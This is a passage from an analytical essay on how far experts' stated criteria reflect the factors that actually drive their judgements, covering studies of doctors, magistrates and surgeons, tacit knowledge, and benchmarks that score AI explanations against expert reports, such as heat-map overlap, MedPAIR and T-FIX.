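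Random error may explain some of this difference. Used weights are estimated from inconsistent judgements, and the error in those estimates makes doctors look less alike, while stated weights have no such error. The migraine task fits this explanation, since the doctors were most consistent there and the difference vanished (0.76 with used weights and 0.75 with stated ones). A later study fits it less well. Harries asked 36 other doctors, from Cornwall, to judge the risk of coronary heart disease in 100 invented patients. The doctors were fairly consistent, with a correlation of 0.62 between their ratings of repeated patients, but agreement between them was still lower with used weights (0.62) than with stated ones (0.82).

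Harries suggests that the weights experts say they give to different factors come partly from shared ideas about what ought to matter. For heart disease, the medical literature describes these ideas in detail. If so, a panel of experts may quickly agree on a list of criteria because they have read the same guidelines, but still judge patients differently.

Experts can also truthfully list the same factor but use it in opposite directions. On the cholesterol task, smoking made 11 doctors less likely to prescribe and three more likely. In Cornwall, smoking raised the estimated risk of heart disease for 32 of the 36 doctors, yet it made 11 of the same 36 less likely to prescribe drugs. Some doctors in the first study explained that they would rather persuade the patient to give up smoking.

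### Poor self-knowledge or poor measurement?

Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that studies of this kind compare the policy a statistician infers from a judge's judgements with the policy the judge describes. A mismatch could come from a fault in either the inference or the description.

The most obvious possible explanation for the mismatch between stated and used weights is that the doctors were inconsistent. Thirty of them judged 100 of the cholesterol patients again about ten months later, in a slightly different format. Their used weights from the two occasions correlated only 0.58 on average, which is lower than the 0.66 between stated and used weights on the original task. Asking the doctors therefore told Harries about as much about their used weights as measuring those weights again would have. Some doctors may have changed their minds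 in the meantime, but even without that, their inconsistency would have kept the correlation between stated and used weights below 1.

Inconsistency can't be the main explanation for the mismatch either. The doctors were about twice as consistent on the migraine task as on the cholesterol task, but their stated weights matched the ones they used hardly any better (0.69 compared with 0.66).

Harries compared only the rankings of the factors to test whether the doctors knew the order of importance but were bad at putting numbers on it. The correlations were 0.59 for cholesterol and 0.64 for migraine, so difficulty with numbers did not explain the mismatch.

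Or perhaps the doctors took "importance" in a clinical sense. Hypertension is important because it endangers the patient, even if it has little to do with whether to prescribe this particular drug. The Cornish study partly tested this idea. When doctors estimate a patient's risk, a clinically important factor should also be important to the judgement, so confusing the two senses should not distort their ratings. But they over-rated factors there too, and their stated and used weights correlated 0.68, almost the same as the 0.69 for deciding whether to prescribe.

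As with the intelligence ratings in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, a correlation of this size doesn't show that the doctors used introspection. Anyone who knows that cholesterol drugs are for people with high cholesterol will correctly give cholesterol the largest weight.

### Looking at a factor and using it

Harries's best guess was that doctors base their ratings on what they remember paying attention to, rather than on what moved their judgements. When the 30 doctors judged the cholesterol patients for the second time, the screen showed only the names of the 13 factors. To see a patient's details, such as blood pressure or weight, the doctor had to press the corresponding bar on a keyboard. The computer recorded this, so Harries could see how often each doctor had looked at each factor.

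Most doctors looked at more than they used. The typical doctor opened between six and seven factors per patient, although, again, only about four on average had a detectable effect. Harries then compared looking, stating and using for the 19 doctors whose used weights had stayed reasonably stable since the first session:

- Stated weights correlated 0.65 with how often the doctor looked at each factor.
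- Stated weights correlated 0.46 with the used weights from the same session as the looking.
- How often the doctor looked correlated 0.59 with those used weights.

The first two figures are the main evidence for Harries's idea, and their difference is statistically significant. The doctors had given their ratings ten months earlier, which puts the ratings at a disadvantage against the third figure. When Harries compared the ratings with the used weights from the same session, the correlation rose to 0.55, which is not significantly different from 0.59. So a colleague who had only watched which facts the doctor looked up could have estimated the used weights about as well as the doctor did.

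Harries, Evans and Dennis (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, conclude that the results are consistent with doctors knowing how much they attend to each piece of information. They describe the patterns of looking and of use as dissimilar, which seems too strong given the thesis's correlation of 0.59. Harries also discusses another explanation that fits the results. Doctors may have a textbook idea of what matters, use it to choose what to look up, and later repeat it when describing what they did. In that case, neither the looking nor the report would come from the other.

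An expert's list of factors may be closer to a list of what a careful doctor checks than to a list of what affects the decision. Such a list is valuable, but a doctor can check blood pressure, for example, without the reading affecting the decision. An explanation of a model is normally supposed to name the factors that did have an effect.

Asking experienced judges to think aloud may not reliably reveal the factors they use. Harries describes a study in which Einhorn, Kleinmuntz and Kleinmuntz compared two models of each person's judgements, a set of rules built from what the person said while judging and a regression fitted to the judgements themselves. The regression predicted new judgements considerably better for a person who was well practised at judging psychological adjustment from personality-test profiles, but the two models did about equally well for a person who judged breakfast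 cereals. Practice may have left the first person with little to say, but the difference may also reflect how hard it is to turn a transcript into rules, and the comparison covered only two people.

### Recognising one's own weights

People might recognise their own judgement policy even if they can't describe it. *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992) tested this with students who had judged potential room-mates. Harries reports that the students picked out the weights they had used from those of all the other students far more often than chance would predict. This is probably the best-known reply to the claim that people have little insight into their judgements.

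Harries repeated the test with 32 of the doctors, again after about ten months. Each doctor saw 12 bar charts of used weights, one of them their own, and chose the three they thought most likely to be theirs. On the cholesterol task, 17 of 30 doctors included their own chart (57%), and on the migraine task 12 of 30 did (40%). Both results are better than the 25% expected from guessing. The doctors then did the same with charts of the ratings they had *stated* ten months before and performed about as well, with 18 of 30 succeeding for cholesterol and 12 of 30 for migraine.

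People need surprisingly little knowledge of how they weigh factors to pick out their own chart. In a questionnaire after Reilly and Doherty's experiment, 57% of the students said they had looked for the factor they considered most important and eliminated charts that didn't show it. Another 16% had eliminated charts that gave weight to a factor they knew they hadn't used. The doctors in Harries's study could have used both strategies even if they were wrong about all the factors in between, because they usually knew their most important factor, and the factors they rated as unimportant usually were.

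The migraine results support this reading. Nearly every doctor gave the most weight to how often the patient had attacks, so knowing their own top factor did little to help doctors tell the charts apart, and fewer succeeded. The doctors who recognised the weights they had used did not have significantly more accurate stated weights than those who failed. Recognition is therefore good evidence that people know the outline of their policy, but weak evidence that the rest of their listed criteria are accurate.

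### Rules that a weighted sum misses

The regression may also misdescribe how the doctor decides. Suppose a doctor first asks whether a patient needs a cholesterol drug, and considers the patient's attitude to treatment only if the answer is yes. For those patients, attitude may be the deciding factor. But if few patients reach that second step, the regression will give attitude a small weight, and a doctor who rates its importance 9 out of 10 will seem to have exaggerated, even though the rating was sensible.

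Many doctors in the Cornish study described interactions between factors. One said that "all the factors interact" and that smoking was probably the most significant multiplier. Harries therefore refitted the models with several of the patterns doctors had mentioned, such as letting well-controlled and poorly controlled diabetes have separate effects, or letting cholesterol multiply the effect of everything else. For prescribing decisions, at least one of the changes improved the fit for 21 of the 36 doctors. If the original models' poor fit had caused the apparent over-rating, these 21 should have had worse correlations between stated and used weights than the other 15, but there was no significant difference. On the risk task, doctors whose fit improved when diabetes was split in two were less likely to have over-rated diabetes. Letting smoking multiply the other factors improved the fit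 on the risk task for only two doctors.

This makes the objection less likely to be right about these doctors, but does not rule it out. Harries tested only a handful of the countless possible rules, and with groups of 21 and 15, only a fairly large difference would have shown up.

A different kind of rule fits some experts' decisions better. *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (Dhami, 2001) studied English magistrates, who decide whether to release a defendant on bail, release them with conditions, or hold them in prison when a court adjourns their case. It compared three models against individual magistrates' decisions on invented cases and the decisions of groups of magistrates in real courts. Two models add up all the factors, so a point in the defendant's favour can make up for a point against. Under the third, the *Matching Heuristic*, a magistrate looks through a few factors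 and bases the decision on a single one, regardless of the rest of the case. This model described and predicted the decisions better than the other two.

If that is how magistrates decide, asking them for a full set of weights makes little sense, and their honest reports would be very short. Correlated factors are also less of a problem in real cases than one might expect, because Dhami found few correlations between the factors presented in court.

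According to the Matching Heuristic, some magistrates relied on factors they should consider under bail law, while others relied on factors to do with the defendant or with crime control. Yet the magistrates did not report these "extra-legal" factors as influential. Doctors mostly made the opposite error of claiming factors they hadn't used, and they were fairly reliable when they said a factor hadn't influenced them. The magistrates may not have known what swayed them. Or they may have known and preferred not to say so, because admitting to extra-legal factors is much riskier for a magistrate than admitting to being influenced by a patient's attitude is for a doctor. The heuristic may also have sometimes picked out a proxy for the factor a magistrate actually used. The magistrates' confidence doesn't help to decide between these explanations, because all of them were highly confident in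 their decisions and most were inconsistent to some degree.

A model trained on such decisions could learn to use the extra-legal factors, much as a hiring model can learn recruiters' preferences. An explanation that faithfully named those factors would then score lower because it differed from the magistrates' own account, even though the model had correctly copied how they decide.

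## What experts know but leave out of their explanations

The English magistrates left out some factors that probably influenced them. Many of the Plymouth doctors made the opposite mistake and claimed factors that had no detectable effect on their ratings, so their reports were partly false. An incomplete report may still be correct in everything it includes, but omissions are harder to detect than false claims.

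Harries varied family history from one invented patient to the next, and so could discover that it carried little weight. Researchers can't use this method to discover that a doctor responds to a patient's posture unless they think to include posture in the case descriptions.

### Why knowledge goes unsaid

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how. In Polanyi's account, they rely on the features of the face without focusing on them, because they are attending to the whole face. Shifting attention to the details can spoil a skilled performance, as when a pianist starts to think about individual fingers. Polanyi accepted that people can convey some of this knowledge with help. A witness who can't describe a suspect may still assemble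 a good likeness from police pictures of noses and mouths, without being able to say how they matched the pictures to their memory.

Polanyi also thought that stating the rule may not help someone who has the skill. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he gave a rule for staying upright on a bicycle, which is to steer into the fall so that, for a given tilt, the sharpness of the turn is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Very few cyclists could state this rule, and nobody learns to ride from it.

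Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, argued in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that knowledge goes unsaid for different reasons, which Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" does not distinguish.

| Collins's term | Why people don't state it | Could anyone state it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | They keep it secret, assume that the listener knows it, or don't realise that it matters | Yes, any particular piece of it, though never all of it at once |
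| Somatic | It lies in the workings of the body and brain, as with balance on a bicycle | Yes, a scientist who studies the skill could, but reading the statement won't give anyone the skill |
| Collective | It lies in the changing practices of a community, as with cycling in a particular city's traffic | Collins thinks not, because people acquire it only by taking part |

Collins found in the 1970s that experts leave much unsaid even when they write for one another. None of the laboratories he studied built a new type of laser from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working one.

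A good interviewer can recover knowledge that an expert has simply left unsaid, but recovering bodily skill requires measuring what the expert does. A model that can learn from examples may not need the knowledge stated at all. Language models have learned many social conventions from text, which is a problem for the view that only participants can acquire them, but the conventions are still just as hard to put on a checklist.

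### Catching a ball

Catching is a useful test case because scientists have a well-supported account of how people do it. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, compared that account with what people say they do.

Suppose someone throws a ball from eye level and it is heading straight for your eyes. Call its horizontal speed v, its total flight time T and the acceleration due to gravity g. If we ignore air resistance, after t seconds the ball is ½gt(T − t) above eye level and v(T − t) away from you. The angle α at which you look up at it therefore satisfies:

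tan α = ½gt(T − t) ÷ v(T − t) = gt ÷ 2v

The tangent of the angle grows at a constant rate, so the angle keeps rising, more and more slowly, until the ball arrives. It rises even while the ball is falling. If the ball will land in front of you, the angle rises and then drops, and if it will go over your head, the angle rises faster and faster towards the end. Air resistance doesn't change these patterns.

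People who run to catch a ball adjust their speed so that the angle of their gaze up to the ball keeps rising at a decreasing rate. Someone running forwards speeds up if the angle starts to drop and slows down if it starts to rise faster. They reach the right place at the right time without having to work out where the ball will land.

Reed and colleagues first asked 18 people who considered themselves better than average at ball games how they would know whether to move to catch a ball. Only one, a physics student, mentioned the angle of gaze, and that student was trying to work out the answer from first principles and got it wrong. Some of the others credited experience. The rest said they judged by the highest point of the ball's flight, but they can't have done so, because nothing in the catcher's view marks that point.

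The researchers then explained the angle of gaze to 24 students and asked how it would change for five kinds of throw. The students did well on four, but scored only 28% for a ball caught at eye level. Most said the angle would go up and then down. They were as confident about this answer as about the others, and skilled players did no better than people who rarely played.

In the last experiment, nine students caught real balls while paying attention to their gaze, then immediately chose from seven descriptions of how its angle had changed. On the catch closest to eye level, one student chose correctly. Six said the angle had risen and then stayed constant, which is nearly right because the angle rises more and more slowly. The other two said it had dropped sharply at the last moment, but film showed that it had kept rising.

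Many people's answers were therefore false, not just incomplete, even when the researchers named the right factor and asked about it directly. Reed and colleagues think people were reasoning from a theory that the eyes must go up and come down because the ball they follow does. This theory gives the right answer for a ball that falls short, which would explain why confidence did not predict accuracy. If so, pressing experts for what they have left out may lead them to confabulate rather than reveal tacit knowledge.

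Perhaps catchers control some other quantity that correlates with the angle, and could have reported it if asked. Reed and colleagues reply that the gaze account explains 99% of the variance in the data, and that no competing account exists for balls thrown straight at the catcher. They also argue that any other quantity would have to be so closely tied to the angle that a catcher aware of it could easily have worked out the right answer. Their reply is persuasive, although the last experiment was very small and diagnosing a patient may involve much more conscious reasoning than catching a ball.

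Reed and colleagues also describe a small neural network that McLeod and Maass trained to run to where a ball would land. The network received the changing angle of gaze and controlled its own acceleration. After about 50 rounds of selection, it used the same strategy as people. An evaluator who compared the network with what good catchers say they do would mark it down for ignoring the highest point of the ball's flight.

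### What surgeons leave out when they teach

Some educators find out what experts omit by using *cognitive task analysis*, a family of interview methods that break a task into its steps and decisions. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons as each taught junior doctors to perform a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three had a reputation as outstanding teachers, and the researchers had told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible.

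An analyst then questioned the surgeons about what they had done and drew up a checklist of 26 steps and 16 decisions, such as whether the bowel was clean enough and how hard they could push without causing harm. While teaching, the surgeons had mentioned 46% to 61% of the steps but explained how to carry out only 26% to 50% of them. They had described 25% to 43% of the decisions.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a similar study of three surgeons who taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening into the airway through the front of the neck. On average, they left out 51% of the 27 actions and 73% of the decisions, though the list had only five decisions. In interviews afterwards, they covered 44% of the whole list from memory and 66% once the interviewer prompted them.

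*An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (2019) states that medical experts typically fail to describe about 70% of their decisions. Studies of three surgeons each are too small to support such a general figure. Sullivan and colleagues also had only one analyst and no agreed outside standard for the procedure, and some decisions may not have arisen with the patient being treated. For example, a surgeon chooses between two kinds of snare only if there is something to remove.

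Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to practice, which had made the surgeons' knowledge so automatic that they had "literally lost access" to it. But the checklist came from interviews with the same three surgeons, who could state these things when someone asked the right questions. Most of what they left out was therefore unsaid in Collins's weakest sense, unless they worked out in the interview what a surgeon ought to do, as Russo's students may have done when they saw the addition problem again. The reconstructed steps do seem useful for teaching. The neonatal article cites a meta-analysis in which teaching based on cognitive task analysis had a large benefit, of 0.87 standard deviations. But this doesn't prove that the experts themselves follow the steps.

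### Giving experts' words to a machine

If experts' explanations were complete, a machine that followed them should reach the experts' conclusions. Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky tested this in 1980 with soybean diseases. They wrote one set of diagnostic rules from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they diagnose diseases, and had a program learn a second set from cases that pathologists had diagnosed.

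*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes how the experts' rules divided signs of disease into significant and confirmatory ones. For powdery mildew, the significant signs were the time of year (August or September), abnormal leaves, and mildew on the upper leaf surface. The confirmatory signs were low rainfall and a normal or high temperature. The program averaged the matches within each group, then weighted the significant average by 0.8 and the confirmatory average by 0.2. A plant with all three significant signs and one of the two confirmatory ones therefore scored 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The program offered the disease with the highest score as its diagnosis, along with any close alternatives.

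These were the results on 340 cases:

| | Experts' stated rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis among those offered | 96.9% | 100% |
| Average number of diagnoses offered | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The experts' stated rules nearly always put the right disease on the shortlist but often didn't rank it first. This looks more like incomplete knowledge than false knowledge. Both the stated and the learned rules described plants in the same vocabulary, so the learned rules had no extra factor to draw on. The experts had mainly left out how to weigh and combine the signs.

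Some of the gap may have arisen in translation, because the researchers, not the pathologists, chose the weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, point out that the learning program also had some expert knowledge built in, so the test compared experts' words alone with experts' words plus cases. There is also some doubt about the data, because Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, passed on letters from Marion Edwards, who could not reproduce the results by hand from the public files, which seem to differ from the originals. Edwards also found two stated rules that conflicted with those files. Under one rule, the root disease rhizoctonia goes with low rainfall, but all ten cases of it in the public files had high rainfall. The pathologists may have been wrong, or someone may have reversed a sign when copying.

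Ben-David and Mandel ran a test without any built-in knowledge. Students each graded about 95 imaginary lecturers on a five-point scale, using four attributes such as teaching method and attitude to students. They then wrote if–then rules meant to reproduce their own grades. Only 14 of the 39 students completed the rules to their own satisfaction. For each of the 14, a neural network trained on 70% of the student's grades predicted the rest better than the student's rules did. The mean squared error averaged 0.32 for the networks and 1.27 for the rules. On average, the rules did worse than giving every lecturer the average grade, which would have produced an error of about 1.

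The students were not experts, and nobody helped them revise their first attempt, as a developer would have done with an expert. But they had only four attributes to consider and knew all of them, so they can't have overlooked one. Like the home renters in the study by Morris and colleagues, they knew which factors they had considered better than they knew how they had combined them.

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* describes an attempt to make a language model imitate each of nine evaluators from language-technology research and the IT industry. The evaluators had scored business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness, and later described their criteria and explained some example scores. The researchers used *model editing*, which changes selected parts of a trained model to insert new information while disturbing the rest as little as possible.

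Given only the evaluator's professional background, the edited model matched the evaluator's score exactly in 20% to 39% of cases. When the researchers added the stated criteria, accuracy fell for seven evaluators, rose for one and stayed the same for another. The largest drop was 13 percentage points, but the other six were below five points. There were only 49 test proposals per evaluator on average, so some of these drops may reflect differences in just a few scores.

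Tacit knowledge could explain why the criteria did not help, but it can't easily explain why they did harm, since an incomplete list should still be better than none. The evaluators may have written their criteria after scoring and been rationalising, or they may have changed their minds. When evaluators scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, while 25% had dropped by a point and 37.5% had risen by a point. The paper does not give the number of scores, and these percentages could have come from just eight.

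The poor result may also be due to the method. The researchers used a single editing technique, of a kind developed mainly for inserting facts, and a single model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, which is very small by 2026 standards. A stronger model that simply read the criteria in its instructions might use them much better. Learning from the evaluators' scores did not work reliably better either, though the soybean experiment might suggest it would. Ordinary further training on each evaluator's scores beat editing with background information for only four of the nine evaluators. The experiment shows that we shouldn't assume stated criteria will help, but it provides little evidence of how much the evaluators knew and could not put into words.

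### Five tools in a hospital

Modern AI tools learn from experts' judgements, so they seem to avoid the need for explanations, but they can still fall short in practice. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) reports an 11-month study of the radiology department in a large US hospital as it assessed five tools. The researchers observed 31 meetings and interviewed managers, who were themselves physicians. One tool outlined brain tumours, one estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays, one picked out urgent chest X-rays, and two looked for breast cancer. The developers reported high accuracy, such as an AUC of 0.99 for bone age, but none of the tools met expectations in the hospital's own pilot studies.

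Lebovitz and colleagues trace the disappointment to a difference between *know-what*, the conclusions that experts record as labels, and *know-how*, the practices they use to reach conclusions they can trust. The managers who looked into the mammogram tool found that the radiologists who provided diagnoses for the study had not looked at patients' earlier images, because the developers wanted a like-for-like comparison with the software. In their everyday work, radiologists consider skipping that step malpractice. The ultrasound tool used two cropped images and ignored clinical information that the managers considered very important.

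But these are poor examples of tacit knowledge. The managers could easily say that a radiologist should look at earlier images and clinical information. The tools lacked this information because of how the developers had set up the task. Some of the missing know-how may well have been harder to state, and one manager spoke of the "art" of managing a patient's case. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of such know-how on accuracy.

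Expert labels can't be the whole explanation either. The mammogram and ultrasound tools also disappointed, though Lebovitz and colleagues list biopsy results as the standard behind the first, and pathology or a physician's diagnosis after one year as the standard behind the second. But the hospital's pilots relied heavily on the judgement of one or two of its own radiologists, and Lebovitz and colleagues give no figures for the results. When the managers examined one of their own brain tumour outlines, they found it patchy. A manager assessing the bone age tool admitted, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are." Some of the apparent errors may therefore have been the radiologists', and others may have come from moving a tool to a hospital with different patients or standards.

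The department went ahead with three of the tools anyway. Managers thought their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that almost anything would improve on it, and they could tolerate some false alarms from a tool that only decided which chest X-rays to read first. They were least sure about the breast cancer tools, where better evidence than expert opinion was available but slow and expensive to collect.

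Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that explanations of a model could reveal which parts of experts' know-how it lacks. That should work for a missing step that any radiologist can name, such as looking at earlier images. But it won't work for know-how that radiologists can't describe, because the evaluator would have nothing to compare the explanation with.

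## Turning expert reports into a score for a model

To score a model against experts, developers need the experts' knowledge in a form they can compare with an explanation. They usually get it in one of four ways.

| Form | Question to the expert | What the answer describes |
|---|---|---|
| Regions marked on images | Where in this image is the abnormality? | The location of a finding in one case, often with the diagnosis already given |
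| Sentences marked as relevant | Which sentences does one need to answer this question? | What one case requires, soon after the expert has judged it |
| Lists of criteria | What should one look at when predicting sepsis? | A textbook rule, perhaps adjusted to the expert's habits |
| Named concepts | Which features matter, and which images show them? | A general habit or textbook rule, plus labels for particular cases |

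Experts answering these questions don't have to report what influenced their own judgement. That avoids some of the problems with introspection, since a radiologist can outline a collapsed lung correctly without knowing how they recognised it. But a high score then means only that the explanation matches a location, a set of useful sentences or a textbook. Concluding that the model works the way experts do requires a further assumption.

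Havaldar and colleagues point to earlier methods that use named concepts. For a *concept bottleneck model*, experts name the features that matter, such as bone spurs on a knee X-ray, and label them in many images. The model first estimates these features and then computes its answer only from those estimates. Another method, TCAV, does not change the model. It measures how strongly the model's output responds to a concept that people have defined with example images. Both methods can handle only concepts that someone has named. A bottleneck model can also use only the experts' concepts by design, so its agreement with their list doesn't show that it weights the concepts sensibly.

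### Regions marked on images

Many tools for explaining image classifiers produce a *heat map*, which colours each part of the image by its estimated influence on the model's output. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, compare heat maps with regions that people consider important. Their main measure is intersection over union:

IoU = |H ∩ S| ÷ |H ∪ S|

H is the set of pixels in the human region, and S is the set that the heat map marks as important. If each contains 100 pixels and they share 50, the IoU is 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33. A second measure, the Pointing Game, only checks whether the most important pixel lies inside the human region. The model's *explanation alignment* is the average of either measure over a dataset.

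Bang and colleagues derived their "human explanations" from information that came with the datasets, without asking anyone for reasons. For handwritten digits, the human region is the digit itself, and for deciding whether someone is smiling, it is an area around the mouth.

The score did expose a shortcut the researchers had planted. They added a coloured square to the corner of each digit image and trained one model on images where the colour indicated the digit, and another on images where the colour was random. On images with informative colours, both models were at least 98% accurate, but the most important pixel lay on the digit in 70% of images for the second model and only 5% for the first. On images with random colours, the first model's accuracy fell to 46%.

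The results for smiles were harder to interpret. Bang and colleagues trained a model on photographs in which nearly all the smiling people had black hair and nearly all the others were blond. Its most important pixel was never in the mouth region. They then trained three models in the same way on balanced photographs, and all three reached 92% or 93% accuracy. The most important pixel was in the mouth in 84% of images for one model, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third. The third model mostly relied on the nose, which Bang and colleagues consider just as legitimate, since people can also recognise a smile from the rest of the face. An evaluator who knew only the mouth scores would have grouped this model with the one that learned from hair colour.

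Bang and colleagues also scored 195 models that classify everyday objects. The scores depended heavily on the method that produced the heat maps. One method gave IoUs between 0 and 0.2, and another gave IoUs between 0.1 and 0.6. Models with higher scores were no better at learning a new set of images from one example per category. The new images were small and simple, so this is only weak evidence that alignment doesn't help models generalise.

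In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) told two radiologists which of ten conditions each X-ray showed and asked them to outline each one. A separate group of radiologists did the same. This let the researchers compare how closely the heat maps matched the first group's outlines with how closely another radiologist would match them.

The best of seven heat-map methods had an average IoU 26.6% lower than the second group's. For lung lesions the gap was 76%. The model was excellent at detecting support devices, with an AUC of 0.969, yet the heat map's most important pixel lay inside the outlined device in only 36% of cases. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether the model or the heat map caused the mismatch. The gap was largest for small or complicated shapes, as one would expect if heat maps are too coarse.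 But heat maps matched the outlines better when the model was more confident, which suggests that some of the mismatch came from the model.

For two conditions, the heat maps came closer to the first group's outlines than the second group's outlines did. *CheXseg* (2021) describes a model that learned to draw outlines from radiologists' markings and heat maps. The model beat the radiologists' score by 156% for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Such figures probably reflect how differently radiologists draw the edges of a vague shadow, rather than superhuman vision.

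An outline shows where a condition is, but a radiologist may have recognised it partly from something elsewhere in the image. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) therefore used eye-tracking data from five radiologists. On one measure, heat maps matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as the radiologists matched one another. Gaze is closer to the judgement than an outline drawn afterwards, but Harries's doctors looked at more factors than they used, and radiologists may also look at areas they don't use. *Saliency-Bench* (2023) scores heat maps for faithfulness as well as for their match with human markings, so that a good match isn't mistaken for a faithful explanation.

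### Sentences marked as relevant

In *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) asked 36 physician trainees to label the sentences in medical exam questions. Each question describes a patient in about 21 sentences on average and offers several answers. The trainees chose an answer, then marked every sentence as highly relevant, of low relevance or irrelevant. The researchers discarded a trainee's labels for any question the trainee had answered wrongly, which left 2,918 of 6,224 sets of labels. They ended up with 1,300 questions that each contained at least one sentence of low or no relevance.

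For the three open models, Hao and colleagues used ContextCite, which estimates how much each sentence contributed to the model's answer. If the trainees had marked eight sentences as highly relevant, for example, the researchers took the eight with the highest ContextCite scores and counted how many matched. They asked the fourth model, GPT-4o, to label the sentences using the trainees' instructions.

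| Model | Concordance with trainees | Spurious rate across four sources of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 66% | 1.6–8.9% |
| Qwen-14B | 56% | 8.8–18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 2.1–6.5% |
| Qwen-72B | 45% | 2.6–8.6% |

Concordance is hard to judge without a baseline. If trainees marked half the sentences in a case as highly relevant, a random selection would match 50% of them.

The *spurious rate* is meant to show how often a model depends on information that the trainees thought it did not need:

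SR = (questions answered correctly from the full case but wrongly from the highly relevant sentences alone) ÷ (questions answered correctly from the full case)

If a model answers 200 questions correctly but gets 10 of those wrong once the other sentences are removed, its spurious rate is 5%.

"Spurious" is too strong a word for this. The instructions told trainees to give low relevance to a sentence that helps rule out a competing diagnosis, so a model that needs such a sentence may be reasoning well. Some answers may also change because the model is unsure and the wording has changed. This could explain why Qwen-14B, which was less accurate than Qwen-72B on three of the four sources, had a much higher spurious rate despite agreeing with the trainees more often. A single score for agreement with trainees would hide that the two measures rank these models in opposite orders.

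Hao and colleagues report that models became more accurate when given only the highly relevant sentences. GPT-4o's accuracy, for instance, rose from 68.5% to 78.7% on clinical challenges from the medical journal *JAMA*. This partly validates the trainees' labels using something other than more human opinion, which few benchmarks of this kind do. If the trainees had confabulated and thrown out sentences needed to find the answer, accuracy should have fallen.

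The size of the gain is doubtful, though. GPT-4o's overall accuracy reportedly rose from 39.3% to 73.0%, but its four separate scores give the first figure when weighted by the full collections, about 4,050 questions, and the second for the selected 1,300. The selected questions are probably easier, because at least one trainee had answered each of them correctly. The *MedPAIR* website now has a re-analysis that uses the same 933 questions in every condition, which is the right comparison for measuring the gain.

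Comparing different ways of shortening the cases is more informative, as long as the cases come from the same questions. On the *JAMA* questions, GPT-4o gained 10.4 percentage points with its own selection, 10.2 with the trainees', 4.0 with Qwen-72B's and 0.7 with Llama-70B's. The trainees' labels were therefore useful, but on these questions they were no more useful than GPT-4o's own.

Even a real gain leaves several things untested:

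- The trainees labelled the sentences after choosing an answer, and only correct answers counted. Someone who has settled on a diagnosis will tend to keep the sentences that support it and drop those that suggest another. The shortened case may therefore give the model a strong hint about the answer.
- The labels describe what is enough to answer the question. A trainee may have been swayed by a sentence they later marked as irrelevant, and the experiment could not detect this.
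- Exam questions often include deliberate distractors, and someone has already decided which facts about the patient to mention. Knowing what to ignore in an exam is not the same as knowing what to look for in a patient.

### Lists of criteria

T-FIX, the benchmark behind the sepsis example, scores written explanations in seven tasks. In the revised version from 2026, a language model, GPT-5-mini, carries out four steps:

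1. It splits the explanation into separate claims.
2. It removes claims that the data don't support or that don't help to explain the prediction.
3. It groups the remaining claims by the expert criteria they relate to. A claim can belong to several groups.
4. It rates how well each group matches its criterion: complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0).

Havaldar and colleagues added the grouping step because experts objected to judging claims one by one when some criteria, such as SIRS, require a combination of signs.

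Each claim then receives the highest rating of any group it belongs to, or 0 if it was removed or fits no criterion. The final score is the average over all n claims:

T-FIX score = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) ÷ n

Suppose an explanation says that the patient has a fever, a fast heart rate, a raised platelet count and a distressed appearance. Havaldar and colleagues give "Fever and high heart rate are potential signs of sepsis" as an example of a complete match with the SIRS criterion, so the first two claims score 1 each. The raised platelet count scores 0 because the relevant criterion concerns low counts. The distressed appearance also scores 0 if nothing in the record supports it. The explanation's score is the average, (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5. The formula rewards explanations that leave out what experts would not have said. Without the last two claims, this explanation would have scored 1,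 even if those two features had influenced the model's prediction.

The score can also penalise relevant evidence. One surgical criterion for gallbladder removal is that the surgeon has exposed the cystic plate, a layer of tissue between the gallbladder and liver. Havaldar and colleagues list as a complete mismatch the claim that dense adhesions hide this plate, because it describes the opposite of the criterion. But a hidden plate is a good reason to call a region unsafe to cut, and another criterion on the same list is that surgeons should change their plan when scarring obscures the anatomy.

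Havaldar and colleagues tested six models available in January 2026, each with four styles of prompt. These are the lowest and highest average scores:

| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating properties of the universe from maps of matter | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Classifying supernovae and other objects in the sky | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Rating politeness | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Recognising emotions | 0.66 | 0.92 |
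| Finding safe areas to cut in gallbladder surgery | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Predicting cardiac arrest | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Predicting sepsis | 0.30 | 0.56 |

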